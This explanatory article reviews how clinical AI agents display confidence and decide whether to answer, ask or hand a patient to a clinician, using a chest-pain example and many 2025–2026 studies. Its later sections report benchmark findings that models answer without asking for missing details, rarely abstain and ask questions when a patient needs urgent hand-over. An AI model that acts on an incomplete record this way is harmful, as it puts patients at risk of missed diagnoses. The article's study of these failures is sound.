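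> Woman, 55, chest pain for two days
>
> Most likely: reflux, 70%
>
> Plan: ECG and troponin today

The full screen starts with the danger:

> Woman, 55, chest pain for two days
>
> Rule out today: acute coronary syndrome, 10%
>
> More likely: reflux, 70%; muscle or rib pain, 20%
>
> Still unclear: whether the pain starts with effort (the patient's answer was ambiguous)
>
> Would help settle it: ECG and troponin today. A raised troponin would point to heart damage. Normal results would lower the risk without excluding it.
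>
> Not assessed: clot in the lung, tear in the aorta

The short screen shows no reason for the tests, so a clinician who sees only that screen could sensibly strike them out. For 100 patients with these probabilities, cancelling the tests would send ten people with a coronary syndrome home untested, while keeping the tests would give 90 people without one an unnecessary ECG and blood test. The clinician can weigh those outcomes only if the screen shows the 10% probability.

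The line about effort shows her where she can do better than the agent. She can ask the patient again, in person or by phone, and a clear answer would shift the probabilities before any test result arrives. The last line addresses the gap in the agent's differential. Without it, three percentages that add up to 100 would look like a complete list.

The full screen takes perhaps four times as long to read as the short form, and a clinician who sees 30 patients a day won't read it for every patient. A reasonable compromise is to use the short form when every plausible diagnosis leads to the same plan, and the full form when a less likely diagnosis would change the patient's care that day.

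### Percentages and colours in experiments

In an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), dermatologists mostly kept their own answers after seeing the software's estimate. The 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). The software's estimate, for example 83% malignant, then appeared on a second slider, and the dermatologists could adjust their own. They knew that the software was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

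Dermatologists who were wrong at first adopted the software's correct answer in only 10.0% of 1,384 cases, which left 1,245 answers wrong. When the software was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 85.6% of 569 cases and accepted the wrong advice in the other 82. Under-reliance was therefore by far the larger problem. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the software every time would have produced 79%.

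Two details of the design make that result less surprising. The software's percentages were random within a narrow band, always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale. Advice given at 83% was therefore no more likely to be right than advice given at 76%, and the dermatologists couldn't use the percentage to tell good advice from bad. The scoring was also strict, because an answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong whatever the lesion was. A dermatologist who started at 30 for a malignant lesion, saw 80 and moved to 50 got no credit for moving 20 points toward the advice. The experiment shows that a bare number from a system of known accuracy may change few minds, but it didn't test how dermatologists would respond to percentages that reflected how likely the advice was to be right.

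Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested software for reading breast ultrasounds, using real confidence scores that varied. Twenty-eight professionals, mostly radiologists, classified images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without help and then with the software in four stages of ten images each. The software gave only its diagnosis in the first stage. The second stage added probabilities, the third added the location of the suspected tumour, and the fourth added areas of high and low confidence within that location. The software was right about 81% of the time.

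A score below 90% made participants more careful. Compared with the stage without scores, their trust fell by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 on a five-point scale, and they took longer to decide. With scores of 90% or more, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than without scores, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

That attribution is plausible but weakly supported. If high scores had caused over-reliance, participants should have agreed with the software more often, but neither trust nor agreement rose significantly. Oddly, the estimated drop in accuracy was larger with low scores, at 8.7 points, but was not statistically significant. Participants also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could explain some of the differences. The finding that participants were more cautious after low scores is better supported. Stress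 also rose significantly when the display combined probabilities with the tumour's location.

The best evidence that a confidence display can improve clinicians' reasoning comes from a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations, as in the earlier trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

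According to the trial's registration record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Green therefore required all three ratings to be 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

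Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the differential, the findings for and against it, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. Since the same physicians saw both cues, the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure at the top of the panel.

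The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it is, because a rating model may easily spot a flaw that somebody wrote into a recommendation. ChatGPT's own mistakes are a harder test, because GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters and could repeat its own error, and the other two may have learned the same misconception. In routine use, some wrong recommendations would probably reach the clinician with an orange or green light.

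Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate "reflux" at 65%, 70% and 75% for the woman with chest pain. The average is 70%, so under the rule the light is red and the clinician looks again, which is helpful. But the light would also be red if the only alternative were a pulled muscle, so the colour doesn't tell the clinician that the woman may have a heart problem.

### Citations and explanations

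An agent can show its sources so that clinicians can check its answers against them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this approach with CORA, an agent that searches guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

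Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table divides the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
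|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians accepted correct advice more often but resisted wrong advice far less often. They gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Following supported advice was still sensible on average, because CORA was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements. A clinician who reads citations carefully and defers to the convincing ones will usually benefit, but will sometimes give up a correct diagnosis.

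Poorly chosen passages also led physicians to reject correct advice, as the bottom row shows. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without apparent support, yet physicians took its answer in only 17 of those 50. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis but cites a page that merely mentions the disease may fail to convince the physician.

These figures show an association but don't prove that the citations caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions. A proper test would present both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, with passages that are merely on the same topic, or without passages.

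The researchers suggest that designers try adding a warning when the search finds little, a label that distinguishes evidence for a diagnosis from text that only matches its topic, and a required check before a physician revises an answer. For example, if a woman has chest pain, a guideline on treating reflux may match the topic of a reflux diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that she has reflux. A label such as "describes treatment, does not support the diagnosis" would make that clear.

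Explanations can also point to the part of the case that makes the model unsure. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, built a method that first compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them. A feature that the model reconstructs badly is probably unlike what it saw in training. The method multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's importance to the prediction, and the sum of these products is the total uncertainty:

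uncertainty = Σ (reconstruction error of feature × importance of feature)

Because the total uncertainty is a sum, the display can show how much each feature contributed, so the clinician can see what to ask about. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man with a total uncertainty of 0.916, of which the entry "smoker: yes" accounted for 0.48. An oncologist who saw this said the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did.

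Wang and colleagues then showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses (40%). However, half of those 30 responses were to wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score, so experts who accepted them were following a misleading score.

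Next, the experts saw which parts of the image drove the uncertainty. Their confidence in the prediction tended to rise when it was right and to fall when it was wrong and the uncertainty score was high. The effect was mixed when the prediction was wrong and the score was low. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. Clinicians can therefore come to trust a wrong answer because its explanation resembles their own reasoning. The study had only five experts, so it is best taken as a source of design ideas.

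### What clinicians say they want

Asking clinicians which display they prefer is much easier than running an experiment. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers about AI agents that issue prescriptions. The survey described two cases that an agent had passed to a clinician because its confidence was low. In the ambiguous case (aleatoric uncertainty), several drugs were defensible. In the unfamiliar case (epistemic uncertainty), the agent's training data contained few similar patients.

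Respondents could choose the agent's decision without confidence information, the decision marked as low confidence, a summary of competing drugs with relative confidence values, or the patient's data alone. They could also answer "unsure" or write in another answer.

| Preferred display | Ambiguous case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
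| Patient data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

For the unfamiliar case, no display had majority support, and some respondents wrote that they wanted both the data and the options. LaRocco and colleagues argue for withholding the recommendation in this case, because the agent has no tested basis for one and automation bias is most harmful when the advice is unfounded. This is a strong argument, but a clinician who has also never seen the rare disease may prefer a weak suggestion to none. The agent could hide the options until she has written down her own first thought, so that she can still consider them without their influencing that thought.

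The prescribers disagreed about whether the reason for low confidence matters. About 60% thought that the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches to the review, and 23% would have handled them the same way. A display that changes format according to the cause also needs an agent that can identify the cause, and current methods for doing this are unreliable. If the agent mistook an unfamiliar patient for an ambiguous one, it would offer a tidy comparison of drugs based on patients unlike her. A safer design would show both the options and the reason for the low confidence, worded as a possibility.

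The survey measured preferences, and a display that clinicians prefer may not lead to better decisions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and they chose between descriptions of screens without having to treat a patient or catch a wrong answer. The survey can show which displays clinicians are likely to accept, which matters because a display can't prevent errors if nobody opens it. But the choice between two acceptable displays should be based on tests like those of Qazi and colleagues.

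Physicians can prefer an agent's displayed steps even when its answers are often wrong. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three physicians 315 cases with medical images, mostly drawn from examinations and textbooks. OpenAI's o3 answered each case once with tools such as literature search and once without. The physicians judged the record of o3's steps more trustworthy with tools than without in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, but o3 with tools answered only 34.9% of cases correctly.

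The physicians also ranked the final answers of o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked o3 with tools first in 49 of the 205 cases where its answer was wrong (23.9%). Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so the figure probably overstates how often they would have acted on a wrong answer.

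Clinicians don't always want to see more of the agent's reasoning. Of the 50 records of steps that the physicians rejected, 21 failed because the agent repeated itself or reasoned for too long. A clinician who wants to check one fact shouldn't have to read through 20 searches to find it, so the screen can show the steps that changed the diagnosis and keep the rest behind a link.

### When a display should interrupt

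All the displays described so far work only if the clinician looks at them. An interrupting display, such as a pop-up that blocks the screen, ensures that she sees the message, but each use makes the next one less effective. Clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue.

The arithmetic works against alerts for rare dangers. Suppose 1,000 patients write in with chest pain and 30 of them have an acute coronary syndrome. An alert that fires for 90% of those 30 and for 20% of the others would produce 27 true alarms and 194 false ones. Only one alert in eight would concern a patient with the disease. (The numbers are invented, but any rare condition produces the same pattern.)

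A better rule uses the clinician's plan as well as the diagnosis. If clinicians had already ordered an ECG for 150 of those 221 patients, alerts about them would add nothing. An alert that fires only when the risk is high and no ECG is on order would interrupt clinicians 71 times and still cover every flagged patient without an ECG order.

The largest test of interruption in the literature on these tools comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool inside Penda's medical record that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes and plan for errors but does not take histories or place orders. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice.

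AI Consult returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the tool found no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her plan unchanged.

Red in AI Consult casts doubt on the clinician's plan, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where a red light cast doubt on the AI's recommendation. A hospital that installed both tools would be teaching its staff to distrust the AI when one tool shows red and to heed it when the other does.

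#### Timing and thresholds

Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. A clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake also has little reason to press a button. The later version runs in the background of every visit.

AI Consult runs its check each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful, so engineers reworked it to reply in under three seconds on average.

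Penda set the thresholds mainly by writing examples of red, yellow and green cases into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts at first. The requests for more history were not unreasonable, but meeting all of them would have required a bigger change in note-taking than the clinics could manage, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics don't offer.

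The first design showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. A later design added the tick for "no concern". Another early fault caused a loop in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert.

#### Results at Penda

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

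The raters judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes. The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

The pop-ups did little by themselves. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of at least one part of the record was still red. The software computed the same ratings for clinicians without AI Consult but hid them, so Penda could compare the two groups. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Many of them evidently acknowledged the pop-up and carried on, even though Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally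 sound.

Penda responded with coaching, respected colleagues who promoted the tool, and a personal report showing each clinician's rate and rank among peers. The rate then fell substantially, and the reduction in errors grew. Because the study's results reflect both the display and the management campaign, a hospital that copied only the traffic light should expect a smaller reduction in errors.

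A low "left in red" rate is also a risky target. A clinician who correctly ignores a bad alert raises her own rate, so the target encourages clinicians to follow alerts whether or not they are right. Reviewing a sample of the visits left in red would show how often clinicians were right to ignore the alert.

During the study, the share of visits that produced a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems in advance. But 35% is still high for a compulsory pop-up meant for safety-critical problems. Every clinician in the AI group who answered Penda's survey said that the tool improved their care, so the pop-ups had not made them reject it after eleven weeks, though alert fatigue could still develop over a year or two.

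For the woman with chest pain, Penda's experience suggests showing the coronary risk at the top of the screen, without a pop-up, while the ECG and troponin test remain in the plan. If the clinician deletes both tests, the agent should interrupt with a pop-up as soon as the clinician leaves that field, before any reply goes to the patient. The pop-up needs to show only the 10% risk, the unanswered question about effort, and a choice between restoring the tests and continuing without them.

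## Choosing whether to answer, ask or hand over

Some agents can reply to patients without showing the case to a clinician. They must first choose whether to decide the case themselves, ask for more information or hand it over to a clinician. The best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Three actions instead of two

Researchers often give a medical model only two options, to answer or to abstain. But "abstain" covers two situations that need different responses. Sometimes another question could resolve the uncertainty, as when a woman with chest pain hasn't said whether it comes on with effort. At other times the case needs a clinician, as when she has answered every useful question and the risk is still too high to treat her at home. If the agent only abstains, the software around it has no way to determine whether to send her another question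 or alert a doctor.

Researchers also use "abstain" in both senses. In Dang and colleagues' KnowGuard system, abstaining means asking the patient another question, and the system cannot involve a clinician. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), it means picking an "abstain" option in an exam question, which ends the exchange.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) replaces abstaining with two separate actions, asking and deferring. The agent can decide (give a diagnosis without a clinician), ask for one more piece of information, or defer (hand over). Four measures describe how an agent uses these actions.

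| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Share decided | Cases the agent decided ÷ all cases |
| Accuracy when deciding | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Premature errors | Wrong decisions on incomplete evidence ÷ all cases with incomplete evidence |
| Share handed over | Cases passed to a clinician ÷ all cases |

A reviewer needs all four measures. An agent that hands over every patient makes no premature errors but saves no work. Accuracy on the cases an agent decides can also mislead. If one agent decides 20 of 100 cases and gets 2 wrong, and another decides 80 and gets 8 wrong, both are 90% accurate, but the second has misdiagnosed four times as many patients.

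These measures don't show whether the agent handed over the right patients. To count missed and unnecessary hand-overs, somebody has to judge which cases needed a clinician.

### The cheapest action for the woman with chest pain

Before the agent asks the woman about effort, it puts her risk of a coronary syndrome at 10%. It can treat her at home for reflux, ask the question, or hand over to a clinician. Suppose that treating her at home costs 100 if she has a coronary syndrome, handing over costs 5 and a question costs 1. The units are arbitrary and cover harm, delay and clinicians' time. (The costs are illustrative, and the calculation ignores all other errors.)

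Deciding now has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, twice the cost of handing over. The two costs are equal at a risk of 5%, because 0.05 × 100 = 5. If these are the only two options, the agent may treat a patient at home only when her coronary risk is below 5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule in general form:

lowest acceptable chance of being right = 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error)

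With the costs above, this is 1 − 5/100, or 95%.

Suppose the agent asks whether exertion brings on the pain. If it does in 80% of patients with a coronary syndrome and in 20% of the others, the answers among 1,000 patients like her would be as follows.

| | Yes, with effort | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No coronary syndrome | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
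| Coronary risk | 31% | 2.7% | 10% |

After a yes, the risk is far above 5%, so the agent hands over at a cost of 5. After a no, the risk is below 5%, so the agent treats her at home at an expected cost of 2.7. The expected cost of asking, including the question itself, is

1 + 0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 2.7 ≈ 4.3

Asking is therefore slightly better by this measure than handing over at once. Clinicians would see 260 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them, but 20 people with a coronary syndrome would be treated at home for reflux.

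In the running case, the patient's answer was unclear. If an unclear answer leaves her risk at 10%, the agent should hand her over after all, and the question will have added 1 to the total loss. If more than about 41% of patients gave unclear answers, handing everyone over without asking would lead to a lower average loss.

The best action also depends on the starting risk. With these figures, the agent should decide at once if the risk is below about 2.6%, ask if it is between 2.6% and 13%, and hand over if it is above 13%. A patient with a 4% risk is below the 5% limit, but the agent should still ask her the question before treating her at home.

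### How the answer changes with the costs

The next table keeps the woman's risk at 10% and changes one cost at a time.

| Missed coronary syndrome | Hand-over | Question | Decide now | Hand over now | Ask first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.3 | Ask |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5.3 | Hand over |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.8 | Hand over |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 10.8 | Decide |
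| 20 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 | Decide |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 6.0 | Hand over |

In the first row, asking is only slightly better than handing over, and small changes can reverse this. If the penalty for asking a question is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the patient takes hours to reply, handing over becomes the better choice.

In the last row, the question is worthless because the agent would hand over whatever she said. Even if she answered no, treating her at home would have an expected loss of 0.027 × 200 = 5.4, which is more than the loss from handing over. A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does, and this is also the starting point for ranking several questions.

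The calculation assumes that the clinician never makes a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula that includes the reliability of whoever receives the case. Suppose the clinician would be wrong about 3% of the patients the agent hands over, at the same cost of 100 each. Handing over then costs 5 + 3 = 8, so the agent may decide a case itself if its risk of error is no more than 8%. A hospital should use this adjustment only if it has measured how often its clinicians err on the cases they're handed. If it overestimates their error rate, the agent will keep patients whom a clinician would have helped.

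It also assumes that the agent's 10% estimate is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the agent's risk estimates are all five percentage points too low, a 5% limit lets it treat patients at home whose true risk is almost 10%.

### Who should set the costs

Researchers and doctors have weighed misses against unnecessary hand-overs in ways that imply very different limits for handing over. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested models on simulated clinic tasks, using a score that adds 1 for each correct choice and subtracts 5 for a missed hand-over and 1 for an unnecessary one. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test of whether models flag dangerous cases, gives a penalty of 7 for a miss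 and 1 for an unnecessary flag. According to *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, most general practitioners in a survey of about 300 would accept up to 50 unnecessary referrals for each coronary case.

| Source of the costs | Hand over when the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 25% |
| MedSafe-Dx | 12.5% |
| Running case | 5% |
| General practitioners' limit | about 2% |

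For MedSafe-Dx, handing over has the lower expected penalty when 7 × risk is greater than 1 × (1 − risk), which means a risk above 12.5%. Zheng and colleagues' threshold is higher partly because they give credits for correct choices, so a ratio such as "5 to 1" doesn't define a threshold by itself. The general practitioners' figure assumes that their limit applies to the lowest-risk patient they would refer, whose risk would be 1 in 51.

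With a coronary risk of 10%, the woman would stay at home under either benchmark's error penalties, but she would see a clinician under the doctors' limit. Neither benchmark's penalties measure actual harm. Zheng and colleagues say so, and Cortico Health Technologies calls its ratio provisional. The benchmarks' cases also include many conditions less dangerous than a heart attack. A hospital therefore shouldn't copy a benchmark's penalties into a working agent.

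The illustrative costs in the running case also look too lenient. Asking first would miss a coronary syndrome in 2% of all patients and 2.7% of those treated at home. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey in the Netherlands, doctors aimed to keep missed cases between 0.1% and 1.0%, although the later paper from the same group puts the acceptable range at 0.5% to 2.5%. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, a study of patients with acute chest pain, cites a common safety standard of less than 1% among patients classed as low risk.

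To apply a 1% limit to each patient while keeping the penalty for a hand-over at 5, the hospital would have to set the penalty for a missed coronary syndrome at 500. The agent should then hand the woman over at once, because even a "no" to the question about effort would leave her risk at 2.7%, which is too high to treat her at home under that limit.

The vendor is poorly placed to set these costs because it doesn't know how many clinicians are on duty or how quickly they can see a patient. Hospital managers know this but have a conflict of interest, since the hospital pays for hand-overs but the patient is harmed if a heart attack is missed. A manager short of staff could raise the cost assigned to a hand-over from 5 to 10, which would double the acceptable risk from 5% to 10% without any visible change in the agent.

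Zheng and colleagues recommend working with the clinical team that governs the service to decide how much weight each outcome should have. That team will probably find it easier to choose between expected outcomes than between abstract weights. A doctor can accept or reject a statement such as "Of 1,000 patients, we see 260 and miss 20 coronary syndromes", and the hospital can use the answer to work out a threshold. Patients should also have a say, because they bear most of the harm from a missed diagnosis.

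### Three models with the same patients

Yang and Wu tested how current models choose between answering, asking and handing over when they are given no penalties for any of these actions. They took 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's record, making 200 test cases. The models saw the revealed facts and a list of possible diseases, but not how much of the record was hidden. A model that asked could choose one hidden fact to see, and then had to answer or hand over.

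| Model | Decided at once | Asked | Handed over at once | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

The last column is a share of the 50 states with a full record, and the others are shares of all 200.

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Disagreement was more common when the models had the full record, occurring in 37 of 50 states. A hospital that replaced Gemini with GPT-5.6 Terra and kept the same prompt might see immediate hand-overs rise from almost none to a quarter of all cases. Some of the difference may be due to reasoning settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults.

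Qwen requested more information in half of the states where the whole record was already visible. These requests may have been reasonable, because Qwen wasn't told that the record was complete, and a complete list of symptoms can still fit two diseases. In a clinic, though, a question that nobody can answer leaves the patient waiting, so the software needs a rule for such cases. The safest rule is to hand the case to a clinician.

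Yang and Wu then gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two options, deciding or abstaining.

| Final outcome for Qwen | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Decided wrongly | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Abstained or handed over | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Asked when nothing was left to reveal | not possible | 12.5% |

The third action did not make Qwen clearly safer. Its share of correct decisions fell by 13.5 percentage points, while its share of wrong decisions fell by only one point, which could be due to chance. With three actions, Qwen decided correctly or handed over in 14 of the 32 states it had decided wrongly with two. But it no longer decided correctly in 43 of the 105 states it had got right with two, and it got only 16 new states right.

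With the full record, wrong decisions fell from 9 of 50 to 2 of 50. This drop doesn't establish a large gain in safety, because Qwen had asked an unanswerable question in 25 of those 50 states and so decided far fewer of them. When the record was incomplete at the start, wrong decisions rose from 23 to 28 of 150.

Most of Qwen's errors came after it had asked a question. It was right in 32 of the 37 states where it decided at once, but in only 46 of the 71 where it decided after one answer. The cases it asked about were probably harder, since it had not decided them at once, but it could still have handed them over after the answer.

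To test whether Qwen's choice of question mattered, Yang and Wu repeated this step with a randomly chosen fact. Qwen decided more often when given the fact it had requested (67.6% of the time, against 57.1%), although this difference was borderline statistically significant. Its decisions were no more accurate (64.8%, against 66.7%).

The penalties from the running case, 1 per question and 5 per hand-over, allow a rough check of whether the third action was worthwhile. Per 100 states, Qwen made one fewer error but asked 65 questions and, if unanswerable questions count as hand-overs, handed over 14.5 more cases. The questions and extra hand-overs add 137.5 to the total penalty, so the third action was worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is higher than that.

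The experiment's synthetic records contain the correct diagnosis, but not whether a careful doctor would have decided, asked or handed over at that point. The experiment also allowed only one question, so a model that needed two had to guess or give up.

### Models that answer when they should stop

Several benchmarks from 2026 test abstention by removing the correct answer from medical exam questions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses one called MedQAbstain. The researchers added an "I abstain" option and told the models that the choice had clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself.

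Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the correct option was removed and the models were allowed to abstain, they still chose an answer 53% to 82% of the time. Telling them to abstain unless highly confident lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Most models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on questions with a correct answer, but Grok 3, which improved the most, lost more.

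Exam questions with no correct option are an unrealistic test of clinical judgment because patients don't present with four answer choices. Handler and colleagues therefore also tested the five models on 861 realistic health conversations. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded all the answers, including their own. When a message lacked necessary details but contained no obvious danger sign, the models answered without asking for those details in 73% to 96% of cases. They failed less often when the message suggested a possible emergency, responding without appropriate urgency in 5% to 36% of cases.

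This pattern matters for chest pain. If the woman had written only that her heartburn was back, her message would have looked harmless, and most of these models would probably have advised her about heartburn without asking when it came on.

The wording of the options also affects how often a model declines to answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from difficult published cases and offered one of three ways to decline. GPT-5.2 declined in over 50% of cases when the option read "None of the above", in 25% when it read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". Labelling the hand-over action as a request for help may therefore lead to fewer hand-overs than a neutral label, so designers should test both.

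Machcha and colleagues found something similar when they measured uncertainty by the size of the model's prediction set. Adding an "abstain" option generally raised models' uncertainty more than removing key facts from the question did. A safe agent's uncertainty should instead depend mainly on the evidence.

Tests that separate asking from handing over show that models also err by asking a question when the patient needs a clinician immediately. Zheng and colleagues built 400 simulated episodes from 40 scenarios and gave five small open models four options: answer, ask, abstain or hand over. In the episodes that required a hand-over, Llama-3.2-3B asked a question 70% of the time and handed over only 10% of the time. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, handed over 68% of the time and asked a question 29% of the time.

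In one episode, a patient requesting a refill of thyroid tablets also reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma-3-4B identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but still asked for clarification. A benchmark with only two actions would count that as appropriate caution. One of the researchers wrote all the reference answers and no clinician reviewed them, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern.

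Current models do much better when the danger is visible. MedSafe-Dx tested whether 20 models would flag dangerous conditions in 900 synthetic patient summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and wrongly flagged 27.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, missed 15.0% and wrongly flagged 16.9%. Only the two Llama models missed any case of heart attack, angina or a clot in the lung.

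Those results probably overstate how well the models choose between actions. Cortico Health Technologies, which builds clinical software, excluded cases whose correct handling was unclear from the summary, which are the hardest to decide. It also used Claude Opus 5.5, the top-ranked model, to help draft the scoring rules. The models couldn't ask questions, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed that a harmless-looking summary was incomplete.

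### Building the rule into the agent

Stating in the prompt how bad a mistake is compared with a handover is the easiest way to make a model take this into account. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this outside medicine, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case, then let it act or hand over. When the prompt didn't compare mistakes with handovers, GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy passed about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano tended to hand over until it reached about 91%.

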